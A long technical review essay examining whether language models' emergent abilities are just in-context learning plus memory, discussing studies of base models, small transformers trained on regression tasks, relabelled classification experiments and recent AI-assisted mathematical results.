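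All three base models date from 2023. Berti and colleagues doubt that the 2024 findings still apply, because later systems such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 solved far harder problems. Newer systems are stronger still, but higher scores alone do not show that the process has changed. However, developers trained o3 and DeepSeek-R1 at length to reason through problems, so one cannot assume that they can do only what their base versions could do with a few demonstrations.

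### Where the reduction can fail

A base model that fails a task without demonstrations may still be able to do it. It may not have identified the task, or may have produced something other than an answer, as GPT-3 and BLOOM often did when asked to translate. This seems to have happened on GSM8K, where the base model scored 0.7 without demonstrations, far below the 25 listed for guessing, and 58.2 with them. A few solved problems can hardly have taught it arithmetic, so it probably already had most of the required ability.

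If demonstrations only make a base model use abilities it already has, that supports the retrieval view but weakens the case against emergent reasoning. The ability that solves the problem would have existed before the prompt, and it could be an ability to reason that the model acquired in pretraining. In-context learning plus memory would then explain how a prompt brings out the ability, but not what the ability is.

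The overlap between demonstrations and instructions has the same limitation. Suppose a student can do long division after reading two worked examples, and also when a teacher says "divide". The student will solve the same problems either way because they use the same skill, but this doesn't show whether they remember the answers or understand division. The overlap also doesn't prove that a model handles both prompts in the same way. Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and demonstrations mostly engage different attention heads, although their results don't rule out that both lead to the same stored ability.

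A deeper problem is that "just in-context learning" is ambiguous. If demonstrations only select a task the model already knows, reducing emergent abilities to in-context learning removes the need for anything new. But if in-context learning includes working out an unfamiliar rule from examples, it is a kind of reasoning. Pan and colleagues found that accuracy with arbitrary labels rose steeply with model size, while accuracy with random labels hardly changed. An ability that improves in this way could be what other researchers mean by emergent reasoning.

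Wei and colleagues tested many of the abilities they call emergent by few-shot prompting, which puts demonstrations in the prompt. They count such an ability as emergent if accuracy is at chance in small models and well above chance in large ones. Saying that these abilities depend on in-context learning mostly restates how Wei and colleagues tested them, and doesn't explain why only large models could use the demonstrations.

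Studies of models' internal workings suggest a partial answer. Berti and colleagues describe 2025 work by Yang and colleagues on prompts with abstract patterns such as ABA, where the first and third items match. Attention heads in the early layers represented each item by its role in the pattern, A or B. Heads in the middle layers used these roles to continue the pattern, and later heads turned the predicted role back into a word. A simple program could read the roles from the model's internal activity with over 98 per cent accuracy, even for words that were new to it. The same structure appeared in three model families with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Four GPT-2 models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, lacked reliable versions of the early heads and did badly on the task.

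This is evidence that larger models have a general method for continuing abstract patterns, though GPT-2 also differs from the newer models in its training data. The method works through in-context learning, so Lu and colleagues could accept it without changing their explanation. But the method is harder to reconcile with the claim that nothing resembling reasoning has emerged.

The memory part of the explanation has clearer support. Berti and colleagues describe a comparison of the Pythia models' outputs with counts of related phrases in their pretraining text. On trivia questions, the outputs followed the counts more closely as the models grew, with a correlation above 0.35 in the largest. On mathematics problems and translation, the relationship weakened with size. Memory therefore explains more of what larger models do on some tasks and less on others. The weaker relationship in mathematics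 shows that something besides remembered phrases contributes there, but it doesn't show whether the models select a known method or reason out a new one.

### Models that lose their in-context ability

A researcher could also test the claim by damaging a model's in-context learning and checking which other abilities disappear. According to Berti and colleagues, Elhady and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this. They continued pretraining Llama 2 7B, which had learned mainly from English, on text in Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. They trained some versions only on the new language and others on a mixture with 20 per cent English.

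Both versions became about equally good at predicting text in the new language, but their accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points. In Basque, only the version with English in its training made the kind of jump that people call emergent, improving by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

To find out why, Elhady and colleagues gave the models seven simple tasks with no words in the prompt. In one, each demonstration paired a list of integers with its largest member, and the model had to give the largest member of a new list. The version without English lost almost all of its ability to do these tasks within 2,000 steps, while the version with English kept more than 94 per cent. The loss came well before the two versions diverged on the multiple-choice tests.

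This is some of the best evidence for the reduction, because the models predicted the new language equally well but differed in their ability to use demonstrations. It is not conclusive, because the weights of the version without English had also moved about seven times as far from their starting values by step 100. Such a large change could have damaged in-context learning and test performance separately. Elhady and colleagues restored the gains by including English only in the first tenth of training, or by averaging the weights over time so that they changed less. Both methods protected the model's in-context ability, but they also reduced the overall disturbance to the model.

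The experiment also does not show which ability the models lost. Finding the largest number in a list is a familiar operation, so a model could fail either because it no longer selects the right operation or because it can no longer infer a rule from examples.

### The order in which skills appear

Lu and colleagues attribute new abilities to stronger in-context learning. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked few-shot abilities through pretraining and found differences between tasks that stronger in-context learning alone does not readily explain. They tested 91 tasks on saved copies of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. Of the tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined simple tasks, such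 as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

One study defined the emergence of a skill as the point in training when accuracy first exceeded a fixed level, such as 80 per cent. Wei and colleagues instead define emergence by comparing models of different sizes. Skills emerged in a similar order across models. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and was never below 0.64, even though some of the models had learned from very different mixtures of text. Copying came first, and simple changes to words came before translation. Tasks with several steps mostly came late.

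All the tasks required the models to use demonstrations, and their early success at copying shows that they could do so long before they could translate. Their later progress must have depended partly on learning the operations and facts that each task involves. In-context learning may also have improved, but a general ability to learn in context would not explain why a model could change a word's case before it could translate one.

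In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. It emerged before one part in 19 cases and before both in three, all of which involved taking the first letter of a word. The overall pattern broadly fits the version of the retrieval view in which a model combines familiar steps, though people chose the parts, and a model may not divide the work in the same way. The models also produced the combined answers directly, which the small transformers of Tong and colleagues could not do.

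The agreement between models depends on the definition of emergence. It fell substantially when Liu and colleagues instead defined emergence as reaching a given fraction of each model's own best score. They suggest that a weak model can reach most of its best score without being able to do the task.

They could also estimate how accuracy on a combined task changed during training, using only the model's scores on other tasks with similar function vectors, the internal representations that can trigger a task. The estimates accounted for about 68 to 84 per cent of the variation. This makes the appearance of skills look less mysterious, but the method doesn't forecast a larger model's skills, because it needs that model's scores on the related tasks.

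### Context-directed extrapolation

In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Bonial and colleagues extend the reduction into a general account of language models, which they call context-directed extrapolation. A model learns priors, or expectations, from its training data, and the prompt determines which of them it uses. In a base model, demonstrations select the priors, and instruction tuning lets a written request select them without demonstrations. They offer this account as an alternative to the view that models are "stochastic parrots", which only produce likely sequences of words, and to the view that models have developed advanced reasoning like that of people.

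Bonial and colleagues describe the limits of models using levels from educational psychology. Remembering means recalling information, understanding means explaining a category and recognizing familiar members of it, and applying means using that understanding when nobody has supplied the relevant generalization. For example, a student who can recognize verbs understands the category, while a linguist who works out the parts of speech in an unknown language applies it. Bonial and colleagues argue that models understand in this limited sense but do not apply that understanding. They say that when a prompt contains demonstrations, the person who chose them has already found the generalization.

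Some of their evidence is dated. They cite the counterfactual tasks of Wu and colleagues, on which models were less accurate under unusual rules, and a 2023 test of recognizing social blunders. The best models on that test, from the Flan-T5 family, scored 0.4, while children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82.

Bonial and colleagues predict that prompt changes that preserve the meaning of the task will affect results more than changes that keep the surface form but disrupt the cue for choosing the right prior. This seems backwards, because if the cue selects what the model uses, disrupting it should have the larger effect. They also predict that results on tests of application will vary widely when the relevant priors are weak, even if the model still does well at remembering and understanding. That is plausible, but a system that reasons unreliably would also give more variable results on unfamiliar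 problems.

Bonial and colleagues name one result that would count against their claim. They say "our account is incomplete" if a model continues to apply its knowledge after adversarial changes to the prompt have ruled out any help from training priors. Such a condition is useful, but this one is very hard to meet because nobody can list all of a model's priors, which in this account include those from post-training. They add that a success demonstrates the application of knowledge only if extrapolation guided by the prompt cannot explain it. Their account sets no fixed limit on extrapolation, so a defender could explain almost any success that way.

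Bonial and colleagues' own example of a new phrase illustrates the problem. Models told that "winking at pringles" means indulging in frivolity could interpret the phrase in new sentences. The meaning cannot have come from pretraining. Bonial and colleagues accept that models learn it from the prompt, but still count this as extrapolation from priors. They also concede that for base models alone, nothing distinguishes their account from stochastic parroting. The difference appears only with instruction-tuned models, so the account does little to settle what demonstrations do in a base model.

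The claim that emergent abilities are in-context learning plus memory is limited to models that work with text alone. It excludes agents, models that use tools, and systems that combine a language model with symbolic programs. The exclusion is reasonable, because a calculator or a proof checker can supply an ability that the model lacks. But it means the claim doesn't cover many of the most capable systems of 2026.

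### Existing patterns and open mathematical problems

Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that extrapolation from pretraining data is "limited to extending existing patterns rather than enabling truly novel inference steps", and they take this as a reason to think that fears of an existential threat from such models are overstated. Solved problems are a poor test of the claim about inference because their solutions may be in the training text, so open problems in mathematics are better.

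The invariant subspace problem was one of these for decades. Let H be a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, which is roughly a space with infinitely many dimensions in which lengths and angles make sense. Let T be a bounded linear operator, a rule that moves the points of H without stretching any of them by more than some fixed factor. The problem asks whether there is always a closed subspace M, other than the zero point and the whole of H, such that

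T(M) ⊆ M

In other words, there would have to be some smaller part of the space that T never moves anything out of. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a proof that the answer is no. An internal version of its model Claude had found an operator with no such subspace, and the company's researchers had confirmed the argument. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the release included a formal version of the proof, which three separate proof checkers accepted.

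A defender of the conclusion could still call this an extension of existing patterns. Mathematicians had already built operators without invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, a broader class where angles need not be defined, and the model could have learned from that work. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reported in May that AI systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature, but that mathematicians had begun to see glimpses of original thought, for example in the solution of a problem posed by Paul Erdős.

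Human mathematicians also reuse techniques, and most of their new results extend earlier ones. "Extending existing patterns" isn't much of a limit if it includes solving a famous open problem. If the phrase means that models cannot take steps that experts would consider new, the results of 2026 are strong evidence against it. The Hilbert-space counterexample is one of these results, and Fortune (2026) reports another from May, when an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős in combinatorial geometry.

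These results bear on the broad conclusion about what models can do, not directly on few-shot prompting. Anthropic's research model is very different from LLaMA-2 with a few demonstrations, and its later training may have taught it methods that no prompt could bring out of a base model. Bonial and colleagues would exclude from their account any result that agents or tools contributed to. A model that could prove a new theorem could also still use a list of labelled film reviews only to select a task it already knows.

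## Small models whose training tasks are all known

Nobody can list every task in a web corpus, so a defender of the retrieval view can always suggest that a seemingly new rule appeared somewhere in it. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on tasks they generate themselves. They know every task in the training data, so they can test the model on a task outside it, and they can often calculate exactly what perfect retrieval of the training tasks would produce.

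### Fitting a line from a prompt

The standard task is linear regression. In the simplest version, each task is a slope w, and

y = w · x + noise

The experimenter fixes a set of slopes before training. To make a training sequence, a program picks one slope from the set, draws new values for x and the noise, and writes out the pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. The transformer learns to predict each y from the earlier pairs and the latest x; the slope is not given. The numbers are new every time, so the model can't succeed by memorizing sequences, but it can memorize the slopes. The test uses a slope from outside the set.

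Suppose the training slopes are 1 and 3, both equally likely, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A test prompt comes from a line with slope 5 and contains one example, x = 1 and y = 5. A pure retriever applies the latent-task formula to the two slopes it knows. Slope 3 misses the example by 2, and slope 1 misses it by 4. With normally distributed noise, the probability of a miss of size m is proportional to e^(−m²/2), so the odds in favour of slope 3 are

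e^(−2) / e^(−8) = e^6, or about 403 to 1

The retriever therefore gives slope 3 a probability of 0.998 and predicts about 6 at x = 2. Least squares, which finds the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, gives slope 5 and predicts 10, the right answer on average.

Most of the experiments use ridge regression as the benchmark for learning, not plain least squares. Ridge regression pulls the estimated slope towards zero when there are few examples:

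slope = sum of x·y / (sum of x² + noise variance)

This is the best possible method if the slopes come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The table shows the predictions at x = 2 when every example in the prompt is x = 1 and y = 5.

| Examples | Retriever | Ridge regression | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.99 | 5.00 | 10 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 8.00 | 10 |
| 16 | 6.00 | 9.41 | 10 |

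With one example, ridge regression does worse than the retriever, because a slope of 5 is very unusual under its assumptions. But its estimate approaches the right slope as examples accumulate, while the retriever puts more and more weight on the wrong one.

The retriever is still the best predictor on the training data. In training, a y of 5 at x = 1 almost always comes from slope 3 with unusually large noise, so the average y at x = 2 is about 6. A model that predicted 10 would add about 16 to its expected squared error on such prompts. Training therefore pushes the model towards retrieval, and a model that handles slope 5 correctly must have a training error above the minimum.

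### The number of training tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that transformers do fall short in this way if they train on enough tasks. Each task was a list of eight slopes, one for each of eight inputs, and each sequence had 16 examples.

With up to about 64 training tasks, an eight-layer transformer closely matched the retriever. It did very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, it began to beat the retriever on new tasks and eventually did about as well as ridge regression.

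To find where the behaviour changes, the researchers increased the number of training sequences without adding tasks. The extra training made a model more like the retriever only when the number of tasks was below a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, it made the model more like ridge regression, even though the retriever would have had a lower training error. In the standard training run of 128 million sequences, a model with 32,768 tasks was trained on nearly 4,000 sequences from each task and still did not specialize in those tasks.

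This is strong evidence against the strict form of the retrieval view, at least for models of this kind. Every new task had a prior probability of zero, so a Bayesian predictor with the training tasks as its prior could never have selected it. The transformer might instead have stored the training tasks imprecisely, so that each covered a small region around it. Raventós and colleagues tested this by blurring the retriever's stored tasks by whatever amount worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than the blurred retriever at intermediate numbers of training tasks.

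The threshold depends on the model, how it is trained and the number of inputs. For a smaller transformer, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making that model deeper or wider raised the threshold, presumably because a larger model can store more tasks. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, lowered it but made the predictions worse. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible slopes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the model can't have relied on having a training task close to every new one.

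### Three phases of learning

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (November 2026), Turnbull and Simon propose that a model trained on a fixed set of tasks becomes able to solve others on the way to memorization. They studied the same regression problem using kernel regression, an older method that predicts the answer to a new prompt from its similarity to the training prompts. The similarity measure is fixed in advance, so the method cannot develop new internal features as a transformer does. That also let them work out mathematically what the method learns and in what order.

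In the first phase, the method ignores the examples and uses the average of the training tasks. In the second, it also uses the products of x and y. If x has mean 0 and variance 1, the average of x · y over a long prompt is close to the slope, whichever line the examples come from, so a rule learned from the training slopes also works for new ones. For a prompt with L examples and d inputs, the estimated task is then roughly

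average training task + L / (L + d + 1) × (true task − average training task)

With 16 examples and eight inputs, the estimate covers 64 per cent of the distance from the average to the true task. In the third phase, the method learns more complicated terms that depend on where the training tasks lie and pull the estimate towards the nearest training task. In the example with slopes 1 and 3, if a long prompt came from a line with slope 5, the prediction at x = 2 would start near 4, rise towards 10 and then fall back to 6 over the three phases.

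Turnbull and Simon conclude that a model that generalizes to new tasks is an unfinished version of a model that memorizes. The second phase depends only on the mean and covariance of the training tasks (their average and how widely they vary in each direction). The third also depends on finer statistics such as kurtosis (how much of the variation comes from extreme values). A large random sample from a normal distribution has little in its finer statistics to memorize, which would explain why the models of Raventós and colleagues needed many tasks.

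If this is right, training on a few well-chosen tasks should be enough for a network to solve new ones. Turnbull and Simon trained a network with fixed random features on four tasks with three inputs, arranged to have a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. It solved new tasks almost perfectly and had not begun to memorize after a billion training samples.

Turnbull and Simon also tested 12-layer transformers, which do learn features. Each was trained on 256 tasks, with the same mean and covariance across the sets of tasks but different kurtosis. All the transformers first approached ridge regression. The one trained on ordinary random tasks began to memorize earliest, one trained on tasks with reduced kurtosis began later, and one trained on tasks with no kurtosis kept generalizing for the whole run. This is good evidence that the account applies beyond kernels. But all of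 these experiments use linear tasks and normally distributed inputs, and Turnbull and Simon do not claim to have shown the same for other kinds of in-context learning.

Learning features may still affect how much accuracy a model loses on familiar tasks as it gets better at new ones. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel method with a model that learns features, using tasks whose answer depends on one weighted sum of the inputs. Adding training tasks narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new tasks for both. The kernel method lost accuracy on the familiar tasks, while the feature learner mainly improved on new ones.

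### Whether memorization always wins in the end

The transformers above the threshold moved further from the retriever as they trained, whereas models that had simply not finished memorizing their training tasks should have moved closer to it. When Raventós and colleagues trained their small models four times as long, the threshold did not change. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes the same split in a simplified model, where the error on new tasks rises during training if there are few training tasks and falls steadily if there are many.

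Limited storage may be the reason. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They found separate circuits for the two strategies. One identifies which training chain produced the sequence and uses that chain's stored probabilities. The other, a form of induction head, counts what followed each earlier occurrence of the current state, which works for any chain, including new ones.

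With few chains, the retrieval circuit took over early. With somewhat more, the induction head formed first and the model generalized for a while before it memorized. This period grew as

(K₂ − K)^(−2)

where K is the number of chains and K₂ is an upper threshold. Halving the distance to the threshold therefore made the period about four times as long. Above K₂, Gibson and colleagues think that the network cannot reliably store and retrieve the chains, so it goes on generalizing indefinitely. On this evidence, the first threshold depends on which circuit forms faster and the second on what the network can hold.

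Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, give a more general explanation, in which a model's strategy depends on a tradeoff between how well the strategy fits the data and how complex it is. A table of stored tasks gets more complex with every task, while a general rule does not. They predicted the behaviour of transformers throughout training in three settings, including regression, by averaging the predictions of a retriever and a generalizer, with weights that changed during training. A trained model can therefore be partly a retriever and partly a generalizer.

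### Functions outside the training families

Every new task in these regression experiments is still a linear function. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, studied what happens when the kind of function is new. They trained transformers with 9.5 million parameters on mixtures of function families.

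One mixture combined linear functions that use all 20 inputs with linear functions that use only two. Sixteen examples are too few to determine 20 slopes but can be enough to find two. The transformer trained on both families did nearly as well on each as a transformer trained on that family alone. It must have used the examples to identify the family and to fit a function within it, so a single prompt can involve both selection and learning.

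Another mixture contained straight lines and sine waves. The model predicted well for either, but its predictions were erratic when the examples came from the sum of a line and a wave and both contributed substantially. It also failed on waves with frequencies far from those common in training, though it handled moderately rare ones. Training frequencies averaged 1, and fewer than about one training sequence in ten million had a frequency above 5 or below 0.01.

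The failure on sums counts against a broad version of the combination reading, that a model can combine familiar tasks in any way. It agrees with the results of Tong and colleagues, whose small transformers could chain three known operations only when the prompt set out the steps. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that a model's abilities depend more on what its training data covers than on any built-in tendency to generalize. Their results fit this conclusion, but training on two families, like training on the five concepts of Xie and colleagues, does little to make a model learn anything more general.

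### The shape of the training distribution

Coverage is a matter of degree, and two theoretical papers from 2025 examine how it affects performance on unusual tasks.

Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, the published version of one of them, studied what happens when extreme tasks are more or less common in training. For an ideal Bayesian predictor with T examples in its prompt, they proved that the error in identifying the task is at most about

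constant × log(1 / p(task)) / T

where p(task) is the density of the training distribution at the true task. Take a task ten standard deviations from the average. Under a normal distribution, log(1/p) is about 51. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, which has much heavier tails, it is about 10. The second predictor needs only a fifth as many examples for the same guarantee.

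A model needs more training tasks to learn a heavy-tailed distribution well. In regression experiments with unlimited training tasks, models trained on light-tailed distributions did best on test tasks close to the training average, and models trained on heavy-tailed ones did best on tasks far from it. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed models lost their advantage. Sequences that depended strongly on their own past also required more tasks. For one such process, cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error, but the same cut barely changed the error for a process with weaker dependence.

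The other paper, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, compares the directions in which training and test tasks vary. A simple measure of the mismatch is the average, over directions, of

variance of test tasks / variance of training tasks

Suppose there are two inputs, and the training slopes vary a lot for the first (variance 1.8) and little for the second (variance 0.2). Test tasks with the same variances have a mismatch of 1. If only one slope varies in the test tasks, with a variance of 2, the mismatch is 0.56 when it is the first slope and 5 when it is the second. Letey and colleagues derived a more exact measure that also accounts for noise, prompt length and the number of training tasks. In a two-layer transformer, its rank correlation with the error on test tasks was 0.99, compared with 0.96 for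 the simple ratio.

In their analysis, adding training tasks could increase the error when the test tasks varied mainly in directions that were weak in training, perhaps because the model learns more precisely that those directions hardly matter. When there were few training tasks, concentrating them more in the strongest directions could work better than matching the test distribution, but this advantage faded as the number of training tasks grew.

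Both papers suggest that the pretraining support is too coarse an idea. A normal distribution gives every slope a density above zero, so every slope lies within the support, but a model may be good at some slopes and nearly useless at others. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise measures diversity by the directions that the training tasks span, not only by their number, and uses this to explain why models sometimes appear to generalize beyond their training distribution.

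### Facts that demonstrations could not bring out

In the regression experiments, every training sequence is a list of examples. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (March 2026) removed this advantage in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*. They asked whether a model that has stored a set of facts can retrieve them from demonstrations if it was never trained on lists.

In an example of the task, a model reads separate descriptions of Niagara Falls, the Colosseum and the Parthenon, each giving the country, the year of construction and other attributes. The prompt is "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," and the correct continuation is "Greece". The model has to infer from the pairs that the relevant attribute is the country.

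The training data was artificial, with 256 subjects and eight types of attribute. Each document described a single subject, and a string of filler tokens before each attribute indicated its type, much as "is located in" indicates a place. A two-layer transformer learned the facts and could supply the right attribute after the filler, but its accuracy was close to zero on prompts containing only subject-attribute pairs.

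The researchers then fine-tuned the model on lists of subject-attribute pairs that covered half of the subjects. Afterwards it could also complete lists that ended with one of the other subjects. Since the fine-tuning data contained nothing about those subjects, the model must have learned a new way to reach facts it had already stored. Fine-tuning also worked when the lists had one to five filler tokens between subject and attribute, so the model did not need training on the exact test format.

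A simpler, one-layer model showed how this can work. One attention head suppressed every attribute that did not belong to the subject, here the Parthenon. Another responded to a token that named the type of attribute by raising the probability of all attributes of that type, such as all countries. Only Greece was both an attribute of the Parthenon and a country. Fine-tuning left the facts stored in the first head unchanged and taught the second to respond to the attributes in the examples, so "Canada" and "Italy" now raised the probability of all countries, as the naming token had before.

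This result suggests that knowledge alone is not enough for retrieval. The model had learned every answer, and the pairs identified the question, but it could not use the pairs until it had learned how. The retrieval view can account for this if a model must also learn in pretraining how to select a task from examples. Vasudeva and colleagues deliberately left such practice out of their pretraining data, but web text is full of lists and parallel sentences, which is probably why GPT-3 could complete similar lists without fine-tuning.

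### What carries over to large language models

The firmest result is that a transformer trained to predict the next item on a finite set of tasks can solve tasks outside that set, so nobody can infer from the training objective alone that language models only retrieve. The objective does not guarantee learning either, because in the same experiments the same network only retrieves when it is trained on too few tasks.

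The role of the training data probably carries over as well. Yang and colleagues' artificial documents about word endings also changed how a smaller, 360-million-parameter language model used its prompt, but penalties on the model's attention did not do so within a billion tokens. Bursty data had a similar influence on the image models described earlier.

The numerical thresholds don't transfer to language models. They depend on model size, the number of inputs and the amount of regularization, and Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a language corpus into tasks and count them. It is also unclear what in language would correspond to a function family, or to the sum of a line and a wave. Even the change from numbers to tokens may matter. When Yadlowsky and colleagues divided their numbers into ranges and treated each range as a token, they could not get the model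 to train properly.

*Learning vs Retrieval* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) tested large models on regression problems directly. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B estimated used-car prices, insurance costs and students' chances of admission from up to three features, given 10, 30 or 100 examples. With the names of the features and output hidden, the models still did better than they did with names but no examples, and better than always guessing the average. Restoring the names improved the estimates further. Replacing the answers in the examples with random numbers produced the worst estimates of all, and these got worse with more examples.

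These models, now old, evidently used both the examples and what they had already learned about cars or insurance. The hidden-name test is the closest to the small-model experiments, but it lacks their main advantage, which is that all the training tasks are known. The datasets were public, so the same rows may have been in the pretraining data, and the models could have recognized them even without the column names.

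## Tasks and knowledge that the training text did not contain

Researchers testing a model trained on the web can only build tasks that are very unlikely to occur in its training text, or invent facts and rules and put them in the prompt.

In 2024, Li and colleagues built tasks that were unlikely to have appeared in the LLaMA-2 models' pretraining, to decide between three accounts of in-context learning. The model might select a whole task from pretraining, run a learning algorithm it acquired in pretraining (such as gradient descent), or combine tasks from pretraining into a new one.

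### Arbitrary labels and scrambled inputs

They started with three ordinary datasets: customer reviews and sentences from film reviews, both labeled by sentiment, and news articles labeled with one of four topics. They then altered either the labels or the inputs. The film review below is invented, but "por" is one of the labels they used.

| Version | Demonstration |
|---|---|
| Original | Review: a warm and funny film. Sentiment: positive |
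| Labels replaced | Review: a warm and funny film. Sentiment: por |
| Inputs replaced | Lamp: seven cloud under brick rope. Glass: positive |

The replacement labels came from lorem ipsum, the mock Latin that designers use as filler text. "Negative" became "Ne", and the four news topics became "Mag", "Am", "Num" and "Lab". The scrambled version replaces words consistently, including "Review" and "Sentiment", so "cloud" always stands for "warm" and is still evidence for the label "positive".

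With replaced labels, LLaMA-2 70B scored near chance when the prompt had only a few demonstrations, but its F1 score rose above 80 per cent as Li and colleagues added more. With enough demonstrations, it did as well on film reviews and news as it had with the ordinary labels. The 7-billion-parameter model also scored well above chance with 32 demonstrations.

With replaced inputs, the 70B model stayed near or below chance, even when the demonstrations filled its context window. Chance was about 41 per cent on average, because two of the datasets have two classes and one has four. To check that these demonstrations contained something to learn, Li and colleagues trained logistic regression on them, a simple method that assigns each token a weight for or against each label. It scored about 50 per cent and improved steadily with more demonstrations.

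Li and colleagues use the replaced labels to reject task selection. Hardly any text on the web labels praise as "por", so a model that could only perform tasks it had seen in training should have had to guess. Their argument agrees with the results for abstract labels described earlier, and it also depends on counting a relabelled task as a new one.

They use the results on scrambled inputs to reject the explanation that the model runs a learning algorithm. For a learner that relies only on the demonstrations, a consistent change to the inputs is no harder to handle than a consistent change to the labels. If the model were such a learner, it should have done about equally well on both, and at least as well as logistic regression.

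Another experiment tested the proposal that a language model implicitly fits a linear model by gradient descent. Each demonstration paired a label word directly with an arbitrary token, such as "positive" with "por", and the test word had always appeared in the demonstrations. A linear regression trained on LLaMA-2's numerical representations of the tokens was right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. LLaMA-2 70B scored 92.7 per cent with the sentiment labels, 93.8 with the news topics and only 59.8 with DBpedia's 14 categories of encyclopedia entry.

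The model is therefore worse than gradient descent at what is essentially looking up a word in a short list. Li and colleagues add that the mappings that were hard for LLaMA-2 were not the ones that were hard for linear regression, but this finding is weak because linear regression got nearly everything right, which left almost no variation to compare.

### What the failure on scrambled text rules out

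The two altered tasks are equivalent only for a learner with no prior information about words. Logistic regression has none about "warm" or "cloud" before it is fitted to the demonstrations, but LLaMA-2 learned a great deal about both words in pretraining.

A model could learn from its demonstrations a rule about the meanings of the inputs rather than their tokens. Such a model would need only a few examples to connect favourable reviews with "por", because it already represents reviews as favourable or unfavourable. It would fail on scrambled text, which would give it misleading meanings. Li and colleagues found this pattern. This explanation also fits the circuit that Gao and Gao traced, which attaches an invented label to the class of a sentence rather than its wording.

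A person would probably do badly on 32 scrambled reviews too, but few people would conclude that humans can't learn from examples. Logistic regression beat chance by only about nine points, so the scrambled task was hard for any learner with so few examples. The experiment is good evidence against an algorithm that treats tokens as bare symbols, but much weaker evidence against algorithms that start from the features pretraining has built, the kind a language model would be most likely to acquire.

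### The evidence for combining tasks

Li and colleagues reject selection and learning as explanations, and argue that the model combines two known tasks, first classifying the sentiment and then replacing the word.

If so, a replacement that is easy to learn by itself should also be easy to learn as part of the full task. They tried 500 random sets of replacement labels for each dataset and found correlations of 0.34 to 0.42 between the two scores, which account for only 12 to 18 per cent of the variation. The two tests also use the same output tokens, so a token that is hard for LLaMA-2 to produce will lower both scores, whether or not the model combines anything.

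They also compared random replacements with ones that follow a familiar relation. The table gives LLaMA-2 70B's scores on the DBpedia categories with 32 demonstrations.

| Replacement for each category name | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Random token | 59.8 |
| Antonym | 84.5 |
| Related keyword | 93.3 |
| Synonym | 95.8 |

Familiar relations clearly help, as the combination account predicts. But they would also help a learner that starts with sensible expectations about which words go together, so the results in the table fit both explanations.

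LLaMA-2 also learned the random labels fairly well on the smaller sets. Li and colleagues suggest that a seemingly arbitrary replacement could be a chain of familiar ones. For example, "adamant" is a synonym of the adjective "firm", and the noun "firm" is a synonym of "company", so two familiar replacements lead from "adamant" to "company". Longer chains lead from "positive" to "tang" and from "negative" to "or". LLaMA-2 70B scored above 90 per cent on replacements of this kind, and its scores generally fell as the chains got longer.

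This demonstration is ingenious, but it weakens the combination account as a theory. If chains of synonyms can connect almost any two words, then almost any relabelling is a possible combination, and the account would have fit whatever the model did with its labels. The model could also have copied the answer for each word from the prompt without following the chain. The fall in scores may just reflect that words far apart in the chain are less related.

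Li and colleagues tested only LLaMA-2 and describe their formal definitions as incomplete. Their results count against the idea that a model can only retrieve a whole task. But the evidence on whether the model combines known tasks or learns a new one is much more evenly balanced than their paper suggests.

### A theory of tasks built from parts

Li and colleagues took the theoretical basis for combination from *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (Hahn and Goyal, 2023). Like Xie and colleagues, Hahn and Goyal treat in-context learning as inference about what process produced the prompt, but they replace Xie and colleagues' fixed list of processes with a grammar that can generate new ones without limit.

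In their theory, documents come from a stock of reusable operations, such as giving a country's capital, converting a currency, or repeating some operation for every item on a list. Take a prompt that pairs several countries with their capitals. The pairs might have come together by chance, in which case nothing follows about the next one. Alternatively, the prompt is one operation, "give the capital", repeated on different countries. The second description is much shorter. A predictor that has learned the grammar will prefer it, because a description with D parts has a probability of at least

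e^(−ρD)

where ρ is a constant of the grammar. The probability can fall steeply as descriptions get longer, but it does not reach zero.

Hahn and Goyal prove a limit on the errors of an ideal predictor. Start with a prompt that has no demonstrations, add them one at a time, and ask for the next answer each time. On average over the choice of examples, the total number of wrong answers across all n prompts is at most

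constant × (Rₙ + D)

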